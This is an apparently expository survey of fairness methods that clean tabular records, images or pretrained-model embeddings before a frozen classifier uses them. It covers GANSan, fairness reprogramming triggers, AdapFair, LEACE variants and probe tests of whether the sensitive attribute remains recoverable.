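On Adult, the parity repair for women lowers AUC by 0.137, while the false-negative repair lowers it by only 0.015. The tailored distributions suggest that this is because the parity repair changes marital status much more. In the data, 18% of the women and 63% of the men are married. The false-negative repair raises the share of married women to 23%, but the parity repair raises it to 39%. The parity repair therefore has to record many unmarried women as married, and the classifier then ranks women partly on this false information.

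If even the best distribution of the target group's features leaves a gap, the relationship between features and outcomes must differ between the groups.

### Sanitised records in the original format

A sanitiser can also work without the classifier's predictions. In *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019) trained one called GANSan that never interacts with the classifier that will use its output. In their example, a job applicant cleans a profile on a phone before sending it, so the employer never receives the original.

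GANSan is an adversarial method whose output has the same columns as its input, apart from S. The sanitiser's loss is a weighted sum:

$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12 - \text{BER}\right) + (1-\alpha)\times\text{reconstruction error}$$

BER is the adversary's balanced error rate, which is 0.5 when the adversary can only guess. In early trials with ordinary reconstruction losses, the sanitiser gave everyone the same profile, which hid S perfectly but made the data useless. Aïvodji and colleagues fixed this by treating each column's error as a separate loss and updating the sanitiser on one loss at a time.

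In one test, which matches the frozen setting exactly, they trained three classifiers on original Adult records and then ran them on sanitised records, with sex as S and α = 0.9875.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Parity gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 86.3% → 83.1% | 0.171 → 0.035 | 0.083 → 0.151 | 0.060 → 0.046 |
| Neural network | 83.8% → 77.2% | 0.194 → 0.025 | 0.078 → 0.117 | 0.091 → 0.031 |
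| Support vector machine | 77.6% → 66.1% | 0.371 → 0.051 | 0.181 → 0.085 | 0.278 → 0.040 |

Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, does best. Its parity gap falls by about four fifths and its accuracy drops by three points, but its true-positive gap nearly doubles, so women who earn over $50,000 may be no better off relative to men who do. Always predicting a low income would be right 75% of the time on this dataset. The neural network has lost most of its advantage over that baseline, and the support vector machine is well below it.

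A more serious problem with these figures is that the sanitiser takes the true label as an input, along with S. A lender doesn't know whether an applicant will repay, so it couldn't run the sanitiser in this form. The label also seems to leak into the cleaned features. Removing information shouldn't make income easier to predict, but new classifiers trained on the cleaned features predicted the original labels with about 91% accuracy, compared with 86% for the best classifier on the original data. The 83% for gradient boosting is therefore probably too high.

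Sanitised records can also describe people unlike any the frozen classifier has had to score. In the most heavily altered record of one test, a divorced 42-year-old from Jamaica with a doctorate became a married 50-year-old from Peru with a bachelor's degree, but the value for years of education was typical of someone who had only finished high school.

### Perturbing images until the network loses track of S

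With access to the inside of a network, the sanitiser can target what the classifier itself extracts from the input. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, did this for photographs. They split the deployed network into a part g that turns an image into internal features and a part f that turns those features into a prediction. A generator G adds a faint pattern to each image, changing no pixel value by more than 0.05, and an adversary predicts S from the internal features. The generator minimises

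$$-L_S \;-\; \alpha H \;+\; \beta L_Y, \qquad \hat x = x + G(x)$$

$L_S$ is the adversary's log loss on $g(\hat x)$, H is the entropy of the adversary's output, and $L_Y$ is the log loss of the deployed classifier's prediction $f(g(\hat x))$. The entropy term discourages the generator from making men's features look like women's and women's look like men's, a problem that Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method also addresses. Gradients pass through the deployed network to the generator, but the network's parameters stay fixed.

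The tests used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with gender as S. When the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, the perturbation reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.568 to 0.062 and accuracy from 82.4% to 79.7%. For blond hair, the gap fell from 0.530 to 0.101 and accuracy from 95.6% to 94.5%. The perturbation leaves the network unchanged, yet on these tasks it performed about as well as retraining the whole network with an adversary, which gave 79.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.072 for attractiveness, and 94.4% and 0.159 for blond hair.

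The demographic parity gap for attractiveness was still 0.27 after cleaning, which is to be expected when the label's base rate differs by gender.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also tried the method on smile detectors from Alibaba and Baidu without access to either company's model. They trained the generator on two networks of their own and uploaded about 20,000 perturbed photographs. On Alibaba's service, the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.095 to 0.037 and accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.9%. On Baidu's, the gap fell from 0.104 to 0.039, but accuracy dropped by nearly three percentage points. These results are encouraging for buyers who have no access to a model's gradients, although smile detection is an easy task and the original gaps were modest.

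### One trigger for everyone

The method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Reprogramming*, is odder, because it adds exactly the same thing to every input. For text it appends about five words, which the paper calls a trigger. For images it replaces a patch, or shrinks the picture and puts a fixed border around it. Training chooses the trigger δ by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\;\Big[\,L_Y(\delta) + \lambda \max_{\phi}\big(-L_S(\delta,\phi)\big)\Big]$$

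$L_Y$ is the fixed classifier's log loss on inputs that carry the trigger. $L_S$ is the log loss of an adversary with parameters φ that predicts S from the classifier's output. If the goal is equalised odds, the adversary also uses the true label.

*Fairness Reprogramming* explains that a constant trigger can remove a difference between people by supplying false evidence about S that outweighs the real evidence. Suppose a classifier of online comments implicitly estimates the probability that a comment concerns Christianity rather than another religion, and that this is 73% for one comment and 27% for another, or log-odds of 1 and −1. A trigger strongly associated with Christianity might add 6 to both log-odds, which raises the probabilities to 99.9% and 99.3%. The classifier then treats the two comments almost alike, however it uses the estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that, as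 the trigger's association with one group approaches certainty, the predictions become independent of S given Y. The proof assumes that evidence about S and evidence about Y come from separate features, which is rarely quite true.

Their triggers behave much as the theory predicts. A separate model assigned one of them, "paul long course parish body", to Christianity with a score of 0.98. Adding this trigger to a harmless comment about Muslims reduced the comment's predicted toxicity from 0.149 to 0.073.

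The trigger works only with a classifier in which evidence about S can saturate. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, an appended constant moves everyone's score by the same amount, which is equivalent to changing the cut-off for everyone.

On about 134,000 test comments, the best text trigger reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.054 to 0.011, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.7%. The gap here is the average of the differences in the two error rates, summed over several groups. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, a border trigger reduced the gap from 0.231 to 0.167, while accuracy fell by one point. A patch trigger reduced it to 0.121, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0%. For comparison, always answering "not blond" would score about 83%. Training the image triggers took 1,627 photographs, about 1% of the number used for the classifier.

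Finding a trigger normally requires gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also estimated gradients from repeated queries to the classifier. This still improved fairness, but it reduced accuracy much more than using the actual gradients did.

### Matching whole score distributions

Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, look at the classifier's score before it becomes a yes or a no. They train a map for each group, $T_0$ and $T_1$, to minimise

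$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, f(T_S(X)))\big] + (1-\lambda)\,W(R_0, R_1)$$

The first term is the fixed classifier's prediction loss on the cleaned features. $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the distributions of the classifier's scores in the two groups, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. When each person has a single score and the groups are the same size, W can be computed by sorting each group by score and pairing people of the same rank.

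In the earlier example, one group has scores of 40 and 80 and the other has 55 and 65, so a cut-off of 60 leaves no parity gap. But the Wasserstein distance based on squared differences is 225, the average squared difference when 40 is paired with 55 and 80 with 65. Reducing this distance to zero would give the groups equal approval rates at every cut-off, so the vendor could later change the cut-off without creating a parity gap.

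Each map is a normalizing flow, a neural network built from reversible steps. Huang and colleagues chose it because it can't lose information that the classifier may need. They call the classifier a black box, but training the maps requires the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its input. A vendor that returns only scores doesn't supply this gradient, and for models built from decision trees it is zero almost everywhere.

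Their largest test used DenseNet-201, an image network with 20 million parameters, to recognise common moles in photographs of skin lesions.

| Sensitive attribute | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy after (74.9% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.171 | 0.047 | 74.8% |
| Sex | 0.117 | 0.062 | 75.9% |
| Age | 0.310 | 0.035 | 66.0% |

The age result involves a large loss of accuracy, partly because the target is questionable. In the test data, 62% of the lesions from patients under 60 were common moles, compared with 19% from older patients. Any classifier that predicts moles equally often in both age groups must therefore get about a fifth of these cases wrong, and a dermatologist would probably not want such a classifier.

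Huang and colleagues also tested fixed classifiers on new populations, for example by applying an income classifier from Michigan to Alabama. The classifier performed so badly in Alabama that adjusting its outputs could not fix the problem, while AdapFair, trained on labelled Alabama data, kept both the fairness gaps and the loss of accuracy small. But a large trainable network in front of a frozen one is close to a new model, so a bank with enough labelled data to train it should also consider replacing the classifier.

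### Fair outputs from features that still reveal S

Most of these methods even out what one classifier does with Z, and leave open what someone else could learn from it.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Needs S for each person at decision time | What training tries to separate from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual distribution | Predictions | Yes | One chosen gap in the decisions |
| GANSan | None | Yes, and the true label | The cleaned record |
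| Image perturbation | Gradients and internal features | No | The network's internal features |
| Constant trigger | Gradients, or many queries | No | The predictions |
| AdapFair | Scores and gradients | Optional | The scores |

AdapFair has a group-blind version for use when S is unknown at decision time. It is a single invertible map T that applies to everyone. Since Z = T(X), the data-processing inequality gives I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S). Since X can be recovered as $T^{-1}(Z)$, the same inequality gives I(X;S) ≤ I(Z;S). Therefore

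$$I(Z;S) = I(X;S)$$

The cleaned features contain exactly as much information about S as the originals, however long training runs. The map can still make decisions fair. For example, suppose a classifier uses only the first of two columns, and that column depends on S while the second does not. Swapping the columns makes the decisions independent of S without removing any information. The group-aware version uses two different maps, which can change I(Z;S), but the objective does not reward reducing it.

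A text trigger also removes nothing from the original comment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that the method works only if the classifier never saw the trigger during training. A classifier trained on inputs with the trigger could learn to ignore it and keep using the real evidence about S, so the method suits a frozen classifier but not one refitted on those inputs.

The adversary used to train the image perturbation receives only the deployed network's internal features. Wang, Dong and colleagues did not train a separate probe on the perturbed photographs, and the changes are so faint that a person could presumably still tell men from women.

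In the two-feature example of Wang, Ustun and Calmon, the repair reduces the false-positive gap to zero but widens the demographic parity gap from 30 points to 41. The best possible probe still identifies the group with about 70% balanced accuracy, down from 90% before the repair.

GANSan is the exception because it is designed to hide S in the record. Three types of probe recovered sex from the original Adult records with 82–86% balanced accuracy and from the sanitised ones with 52–53%. Aïvodji and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger probe might do better.

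With the other methods, the user should treat Z as sensitive data.

### Why not just move the threshold?

A bank that receives scores and knows S could use a lower cut-off for group B instead of cleaning the features. Cerrato and colleagues argue that such adjustments are optimal when S is available. Their argument is especially strong here because the parity repair on Adult shuffled the order of the women's scores, which lowered their AUC. A separate cut-off for women would also have closed the gap, without changing their order or AUC. If the score ranks people well within each group, approving the highest-scoring members of each is the most accurate way to reach any chosen pair of approval rates.

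Moving a single cut-off shared by everyone is much less effective. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested this on early warning systems that a vendor controls. Tuning the shared cut-off for fairness moved it from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, with only modest effects. Giving fairness more weight moved it back towards 0.50. Refitting the scores separately for each group also changed little, but that procedure makes the scores more accurate and does not aim to equalise approval rates. Neither result is evidence against choosing a separate cut-off for each group to close a gap.

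Outputs can also be adjusted when S is unknown at decision time. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) has a version that works without S, although the version that uses S is usually fairer. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) adds to the model's raw score a learned correction that depends on the person's features but not on S. *BiasGuard* (2025), also designed for models that can't be retrained, generates synthetic copies of a person's record with the opposite value of S and uses them to adjust the outcome.

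Cleaning the inputs still has advantages in some situations, such as when the classifier returns only yes or no. To raise group B's approvals from 30 to 56 in the opening example, a bank without scores would have to approve 26 of the 70 rejected applicants at random. On average, 6 of them would repay and 20 would default. A sanitiser can use the features to favour rejected applicants who resemble approved ones, so it should choose better than chance.

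If the cut-off changes, the 2024 framework's fairness no longer holds, and the user has to run the procedure again. AdapFair avoids this by evening out the whole score distribution across groups. But an output method can do the same by treating the score as a quantity to predict fairly, so the advantage is not unique to cleaning.

Cleaning can also help when the scores are poor. The argument for thresholds depends on the score already capturing what the features reveal about the outcome. If it doesn't, as in the Alabama test, a sanitiser trained on new labels can encode neglected information in a form the classifier will use, which changing the threshold can't do.

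The evidence from direct comparisons is mixed. On CelebA, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared their triggers with four methods that alter predictions. For equalised odds, the border trigger reached a gap of 0.167 at 95.1% accuracy, while the best of the four reached 0.169 at 92.7%. For demographic parity, the patch trigger reached 0.040 at 91.7%, about the same as one of the four, which reached 0.047 at 91.9%. The triggers do not use S at decision time. The methods' inventors ran these comparisons, though an independent image benchmark has since included two of the methods above.

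Cleaning is still most clearly useful in the situation described earlier, where one party controls the data and another controls the classifier. A job applicant can't change an employer's threshold, and a credit bureau can't change a bank's, but both control the records they send.

### Group-aware cleaning and disparate treatment

US law distinguishes disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes, from disparate treatment, which Huang and colleagues describe as any explicit use of a sensitive attribute by an algorithm. They say that a developer can easily avoid disparate treatment by leaving S out of the inputs, but their own group-aware version does not avoid it, because it sends each person through $T_0$ or $T_1$ according to S. The classifier never receives S, but the system as a whole uses it, just as a system with separate cut-offs does. A lender that is barred from setting a lower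 cut-off for women may therefore also be barred from editing their records.

Wang, Ustun and Calmon limit their method to areas where using the sensitive attribute S is legal and ethical. Their examples are medicine, where using sensitive attributes in prediction is acceptable, and US credit scoring, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits the use of age. They also argue that their repair is easier to defend than most because it changes records in only one group and aims to benefit that group on average, which gives its members a reason to disclose S. Some members may still be worse off, because a random change to a record may turn an approval into a rejection.

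A group-blind sanitiser does not explicitly use S at decision time, but it usually loses some accuracy or fairness as a result, as in the earlier example of a lender with a single yes-or-no feature.

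## What changes when the features come from a large pretrained model?

Many classifiers now take their input from a large pretrained model instead of from columns such as income and age. The large model turns a photograph, a comment or a medical note into an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a small classifier called the head classifies that list. Retraining the large model is usually too expensive, so the sanitiser goes between the model and the head, where it turns the original embedding X into a cleaned embedding Z.

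Cleaning embeddings can't produce an impossible record, as cleaning tabular data can, because the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. But "frozen" becomes ambiguous, because in this literature it normally refers to the large model rather than the classifier head. Most researchers clean the embeddings and then fit a new head, which takes little compute, but a bank that bought the model and head together can't refit the head.

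### Removing the directions that predict S

For pretrained features, the main alternative to bottleneck and adversarial training is linear concept erasure, which finds the directions in the embedding space that predict S and removes them. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats this as a restricted adversarial game, in which the sanitiser may delete only a few directions and the adversary must be linear. Some versions of this game have an exact solution. *LEACE* (2023) provides a formula that prevents every linear probe from predicting S and requires no adversarial training.

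A linear probe can predict group membership better than a constant score if and only if the groups have different average embeddings. If the averages are equal, any linear score has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, such as log loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average never increases the loss, so no linear probe beats a constant score. If the averages differ, a probe can improve on a constant score by raising it slightly in the direction of one group's average.

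For two groups, the LEACE edit is

$$z = x - c\,\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}c}$$

Here μ is the overall average embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix and c is the difference between the group averages. The fraction is proportional to a linear regression's prediction of S minus the average prediction. The edit moves each embedding parallel to the line between the two group averages until the regression gives everyone the same prediction. Among linear edits that equalise the group averages, this one changes the embeddings least in average squared distance.

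In this example, each group has two people and each embedding has two numbers. For comparison, the example also includes a plain projection, which sets the first number to its overall average of zero.

| | Original | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (4, 4) | (0, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Group A | (0, −4) | (0, −4) | (−2, −4) |
| Group B | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Group B | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |

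The group averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) before cleaning and (0, 0) after either edit. LEACE replaces the first number with half of the second, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. The average squared change is 4 for LEACE and 6.5 for the plain projection.

After either edit, a linear probe trained with log loss gives everyone a 50% chance of being in group A. But the second number is 4 or −4 in group A and 2 or −2 in group B, so a nonlinear probe that squares it identifies everyone's group. Even a linear head can treat the groups differently. If it approves people whose second number is above 3, it approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

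### The choice of edit matters for a frozen head

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proves that a linear head refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either of two projections that remove the same directions. In the example, both edits leave only the information in the second number, which a new head can rescale as needed.

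Suppose a frozen head, which can't adjust to edited embeddings, approves people whose two embedding values add up to more than 2.5. On the original embeddings, it approves one person in group A and nobody in group B. The plain projection doesn't change this, but after LEACE the head approves one person from each group. This improvement is accidental, because the LEACE formula doesn't use the head's weights. Keeping the average change to the embeddings small helps preserve the head's accuracy but doesn't guarantee fair decisions.

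### Group-aware edits can expose the group

The simplest group-aware edit subtracts each group's average from its members' embeddings. This also equalises the averages, but it can make S easier to recover. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Someone who sees the number can guess the group with 60% accuracy. After subtraction, the possible values are 0.4 and −0.6 in group A and 0.6 and −0.4 in group B, so every value identifies the group.

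EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a group-aware version of LEACE and warns about this problem. It recommends the ordinary version for training a deep network on the cleaned embeddings.

### Erasing the wrong thing

Hospitals can share embeddings of X-rays for research without sharing the images. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what cleaned embeddings still reveal beyond the diagnosis researchers are supposed to predict. Their main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label Y was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and S was whether the image showed a chest tube, which shows the patient has had invasive treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

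Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess fairly well whether a patient has a tube. For He and colleagues, leakage is only the information about the tube that the embedding adds among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE instead equalises the average embeddings of all patients with a tube and all patients without one.

The two targets conflict, for the same reason that marginal and class-conditional invariance do. Collapsed lungs are far more common in images with a tube, so a linear score that detects them and is otherwise unaffected by tubes has a higher average for those images. LEACE removes that difference, so any useful linear score after LEACE must differ by tube status among patients with the same diagnosis.

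He and colleagues proposed a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. They compared it with LEACE on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, and fitted new classifiers after each edit. The table gives AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
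| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear or neural probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, probe without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE makes the linear classifier much worse, mostly for patients with a tube. The AUC for telling images of an untreated collapsed lung from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube falls from 0.886 to 0.808, but for a treated collapsed lung it falls from 0.949 to 0.614. To equalise the overall averages, LEACE has to lower the scores of images with a tube, including those that show a collapsed lung, relative to images without a tube.

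The LEACE embeddings would nevertheless have passed two common checks. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theory requires. A probe without the diagnosis reaches 0.804, which is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would allow. Neither check would detect the score of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis.

TC-LEACE recovers about three quarters of the linear classifier's lost AUC, with about the same leakage as LEACE by this measure. Fitting it requires both Y and S for each training image, but applying it requires neither. One of its two directions was estimated from only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung, which is very few for a 768-dimensional embedding.

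He and colleagues also tested an existing method that removes the average difference between groups and needs S for every image. Compared with no cleaning, it raised the AUC of a neural probe among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14, which is consistent with the repayment example.

On CelebA, He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of facial attributes with four pretrained models. After LEACE, linear probes on new photographs had an average AUC of about 0.54 to 0.55, but neural probes still reached 0.86 to 0.90. TC-LEACE clearly helped linear classifiers when Y and S were strongly related. Across all pairs, most of which were weakly related, the improvement did not pass the significance test they had set in advance.

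### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Some methods use written descriptions to find the directions to remove. They rely on models such as CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space, so the caption "a photo of a city street" provides a direction for city backgrounds. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on UrbanCars, where the task is to distinguish two types of vehicle. In the training images, both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of vehicle, so a classifier can use either as a shortcut.

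The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test images in which both shortcuts are misleading. The fixed classifier compares each image embedding with CLIP's embeddings of the class names and has no fitted parameters. The refitted classifier is a linear head trained on the cleaned embeddings.

| Cleaning method | Fixed classifier | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, shortcuts proposed by a language model | 1.6% | 3.2% |
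| PRISM, true shortcuts named | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini, shortcuts proposed by a language model | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, true shortcuts named | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Mertia and colleagues' linear map | 81.2% | 81.2% |

PRISM learns a projection from the descriptions, while PRISM-mini removes the described directions. Both improve the fixed classifier's results, which were very poor before cleaning, but the refitted head does worse with either method than with no cleaning. Testing only with the fixed classifier would therefore have made both methods look helpful.

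Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two shortcuts overlap. The background and object directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves about 81% of the other's length. A head trained on the result can rely more heavily on whatever remains. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Overall accuracy with a refitted head also dropped, from 81% to 61% for PRISM without the true names, so the projection may simply have removed information about the vehicles. The fixed classifier's results for PRISM-mini show a small sign of substitution. Naming both true shortcuts raised its worst accuracy with misleading backgrounds from 24% to 27%, but lowered it with misleading objects from 27% to 21%.

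Their own method doesn't require knowledge of the shortcuts. It selects pairs of training images from different classes that have unusually similar embeddings. On UrbanCars, 95% of the selected pairs shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18% of all pairs from different classes. The method then trains a linear map to push these pairs apart and to pull together images of the same class that are far apart.

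Methods based on descriptions do better when there is a single familiar shortcut. On face photographs with age as the label and one demographic shortcut, PRISM raised the fixed classifier's worst-group accuracy from 38% to 88%. With a refitted head, it rose from 78% to 83% when only 0.5% of the training images went against the shortcut.

### Erasure without attribute labels

A company may want to remove S without having recorded it for anyone. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used the short biographies that people write on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The task was to predict whether an answer would get a high score. Their method, H-SAL, works as follows:

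1. Compute an embedding x of each question and answer, and an embedding h of the author's biography.
2. Average the products $xh^\top$ over everyone, which gives a matrix showing how the two embeddings vary together.
3. Find the 50 directions in x with the strongest relationship to h.
4. Remove those directions from x and fit a new classifier.

H-SAL was compared with SAL, an earlier method that uses labels for S, and fairness was measured by the gap in true-positive rates. On data from the programming site Stack Overflow, with country as S, H-SAL reduced the gap from 11.5 to 2.0 points and SAL reduced it to 3.4. With gender as S, H-SAL increased the gap from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

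Across five attributes and four sites, H-SAL had a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of 20 comparisons and tied in two, but its classifier was less accurate in all 20. Part of the difference may come from H-SAL removing 50 directions while SAL removes only as many as the attribute requires. Removing 50 random directions had little effect, so the biographies help find relevant directions. But the classifiers were weak even before any directions were removed, with 54% to 71% accuracy on balanced data, and gaps tend to shrink as a classifier's accuracy approaches chance. For country on the mathematics site, H-SAL reduced the gap from 9.7 to 4.2 points while accuracy fell from 61% to 57%.

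### Adding noise to a sensitive component

*FairNVT* keeps a vision transformer frozen and adds two sets of small trainable layers, called adapters. One produces an embedding for the task, and the other an embedding that predicts S. The method limits the length of the second embedding, adds random noise to it and joins it to the task embedding. Training also penalises the demographic parity gap directly. The head trains together with the adapters, so the method doesn't suit a fixed classifier.

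On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as S, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.1% and the parity gap fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points. Much of the fairness gain came from the direct penalty, which alone reduced the gap to 11.1 points. In a second task, predicting whether annotators had marked a nose as big, the parity gap was 22.2 points with the penalty alone and 22.9 with the full method. The extra components raised accuracy from 80.7% to 83.4% on this task but did not improve fairness.

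Separate probes predicted gender with 99% accuracy from the sensitive embedding before noise was added, 68% from the task embedding and 52% from the joined embedding. The 52% understates how much gender information the joined embedding holds, because that embedding contains the whole task embedding, and a probe using only that part could still reach 68%.

The noise also offers little protection against repeated access. The system adds new noise each time it is used, so averaging 50 noisy versions of the same photograph's features cancels most of it. A probe given that average predicted gender with 92.5% accuracy.

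### Closed-form edits and trained sanitisers

Adversarial training can also clean embeddings. *fairBERTs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it with the language models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). A generator takes the model's output for every word in a comment and produces a vector, which the method adds to the embedding that the head uses. An adversary tries to predict whether the comment mentions men or women.

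In the main version, the head trains together with the generator. Li and colleagues also added the generated numbers to the embeddings of conventionally trained models without changing those models' heads. The results below are for detecting toxic comments.

| Model and head | Accuracy | Parity gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no cleaning | 93.3% | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| BERT, fixed head | 90.7% | 0.032 | 0.035 |
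| BERT, head trained with the generator | 90.7% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| RoBERTa, no cleaning | 92.0% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| RoBERTa, fixed head | 90.5% | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| RoBERTa, head trained with the generator | 90.9% | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With a fixed head, the method roughly halves the parity gap. Training the head too nearly closes the gap at similar accuracy. The generator was trained with a different head, so a generator trained for the fixed head might do better. Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions to check whether gender information had disappeared, but such a plot is much weaker evidence than a probe.

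Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, compared the two approaches more directly, on embeddings from a language model that summarises hospital notes. They trained adapters through a gradient reversal layer to make the patient's recorded race hard to predict from the embedding of the last word of the prompt. A linear probe then predicted race with 20.3% accuracy and a neural probe with 20.6%, where guessing among the five equally common categories gives 20%. After the best of the simple linear edits, the figures were 20.5% and 21.2%. These differences are well within the margin of error, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that linear edits are insufficient. There was also little information about race to remove, since the probes reached only 23.0% and 21.9% when the model was trained without the adversary.

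After the adapters were trained, race was still predictable with about 32% accuracy from the average of all the prompt's word embeddings, which the adversary had not seen during training. Continuing training from 1,200 to 2,000 steps raised the neural probe's accuracy on the targeted embedding from 20.6% to 22.8%, so the result depended on when training stopped.

A closed-form edit such as LEACE avoids that uncertainty. It needs only averages and covariances and gives the same answer every time. Its guarantee against linear probes is exact on the data used to fit it but only approximate on new data, and it doesn't cover nonlinear probes. The damage to a linear classifier is also partly predictable. On CelebA, He and colleagues used only the original embeddings to estimate the part of the AUC loss that comes from comparing images in different groups, with an average error of about 0.003.

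A trained sanitiser can target nonlinear information about S, although other probes may still recover it. It can also adjust the embeddings to suit a frozen head. LEACE can't adapt its edit to the head, so a bank with a frozen head would have to apply LEACE and then measure accuracy and fairness on its own labelled cases.

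## Can the sensitive attribute still be recovered from cleaned features?

The sensitive attribute S can often be recovered from the cleaned features Z, even when a classifier's decisions on those features look fair. The usual way to check is to train a separate model, called a probe, to predict S from Z after cleaning. If the probe predicts S well for people outside its training data, Z still contains information about S. A poor score may only mean that the probe was weak, so some methods try to prove a limit that holds for every later classifier.

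### Eight methods on six datasets

Cerrato and colleagues ran a very large test of this kind on Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and US census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose these states because flexible models predicted race from the census features much better than linear models did, which suggested S would be hard to remove.

For each of eight sanitisers and each dataset, they repeated these steps on 15 random splits of the data:

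1. Try 100 settings of the method and keep the one that predicts the label Y best, with no weight on fairness.
2. Retrain with a fairness weight γ of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Training minimises (1 − γ) times the prediction loss plus γ times the fairness loss.
3. Take Z from the network's second-to-last layer.
4. Run automated machine-learning software, which searches through many types of model and their settings, to predict S from Z. Score the result on people held out from training.

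This took about 225,000 model fits for the sanitisers and 110,000 for the probes.

Most methods reached similar combinations of accuracy and fairness in their decisions. The main exception was on COMPAS, where an adversarial classifier trained with gradient reversal did best. To measure fairness, Cerrato and colleagues calculated the demographic parity gap at 100 different cut-offs and combined the results into one number. Raising γ generally made decisions fairer.

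The probes separated the methods much more clearly. At high γ, recovery of S fell close to chance for four sanitisers that add noise or round their output: the variational fair autoencoder, the group-blind method of Moyer and colleagues, a network with random binary units, and a version of that network that rounds instead of drawing random bits. Recovery stayed well above chance, at many or all values of γ, for the four that do neither: the adversarial classifier, a method that penalises differences between the groups' codes, the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues (in a software version that always returns the same numbers for the same person), and a pair of invertible networks. The invertible networks are meant to collect everything about S in one number, which is then set to zero, but S could still be recovered from the other numbers.

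A sanitiser trained at γ = 1 can pass the probe test with a code that is useless for the task, because training gives no weight to predicting Y. The variational fair autoencoder's good result differs from two earlier tests on Adult, in which probes easily recovered sex from its codes. A heavier fairness penalty may explain the difference.

### Fair decisions from a weak classifier

The adversarial classifier made fair decisions on COMPAS from features that still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the classifier's final stage had become weak. When the sensitive attribute S and the label Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y badly also tends to treat the groups alike.

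In the opening loan example, approving 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups gave 80% accuracy and a parity gap of 12 points. If a fairness penalty weakens the classifier's last layer until it approves 55% of repayers and 45% of defaulters, accuracy falls to 55% and the gap shrinks to 2 points. The features going into that layer could be the same in both cases.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The last layer can also learn to ignore the parts of Z that reveal S, which makes decisions fairer with less loss of accuracy.

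### One-to-one maps preserve information about S

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why sanitisers without noise or rounding leak. Each layer of a neural network computes σ(Ax + b), where A is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is a fixed function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. Tanh is one-to-one, meaning it never sends two different inputs to the same output. If each whole layer is also one-to-one, someone who knows the network can work backwards from Z to X.

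Their theorem states that such a network keeps all the information about S:

$$I(Z;S) = I(X;S)$$

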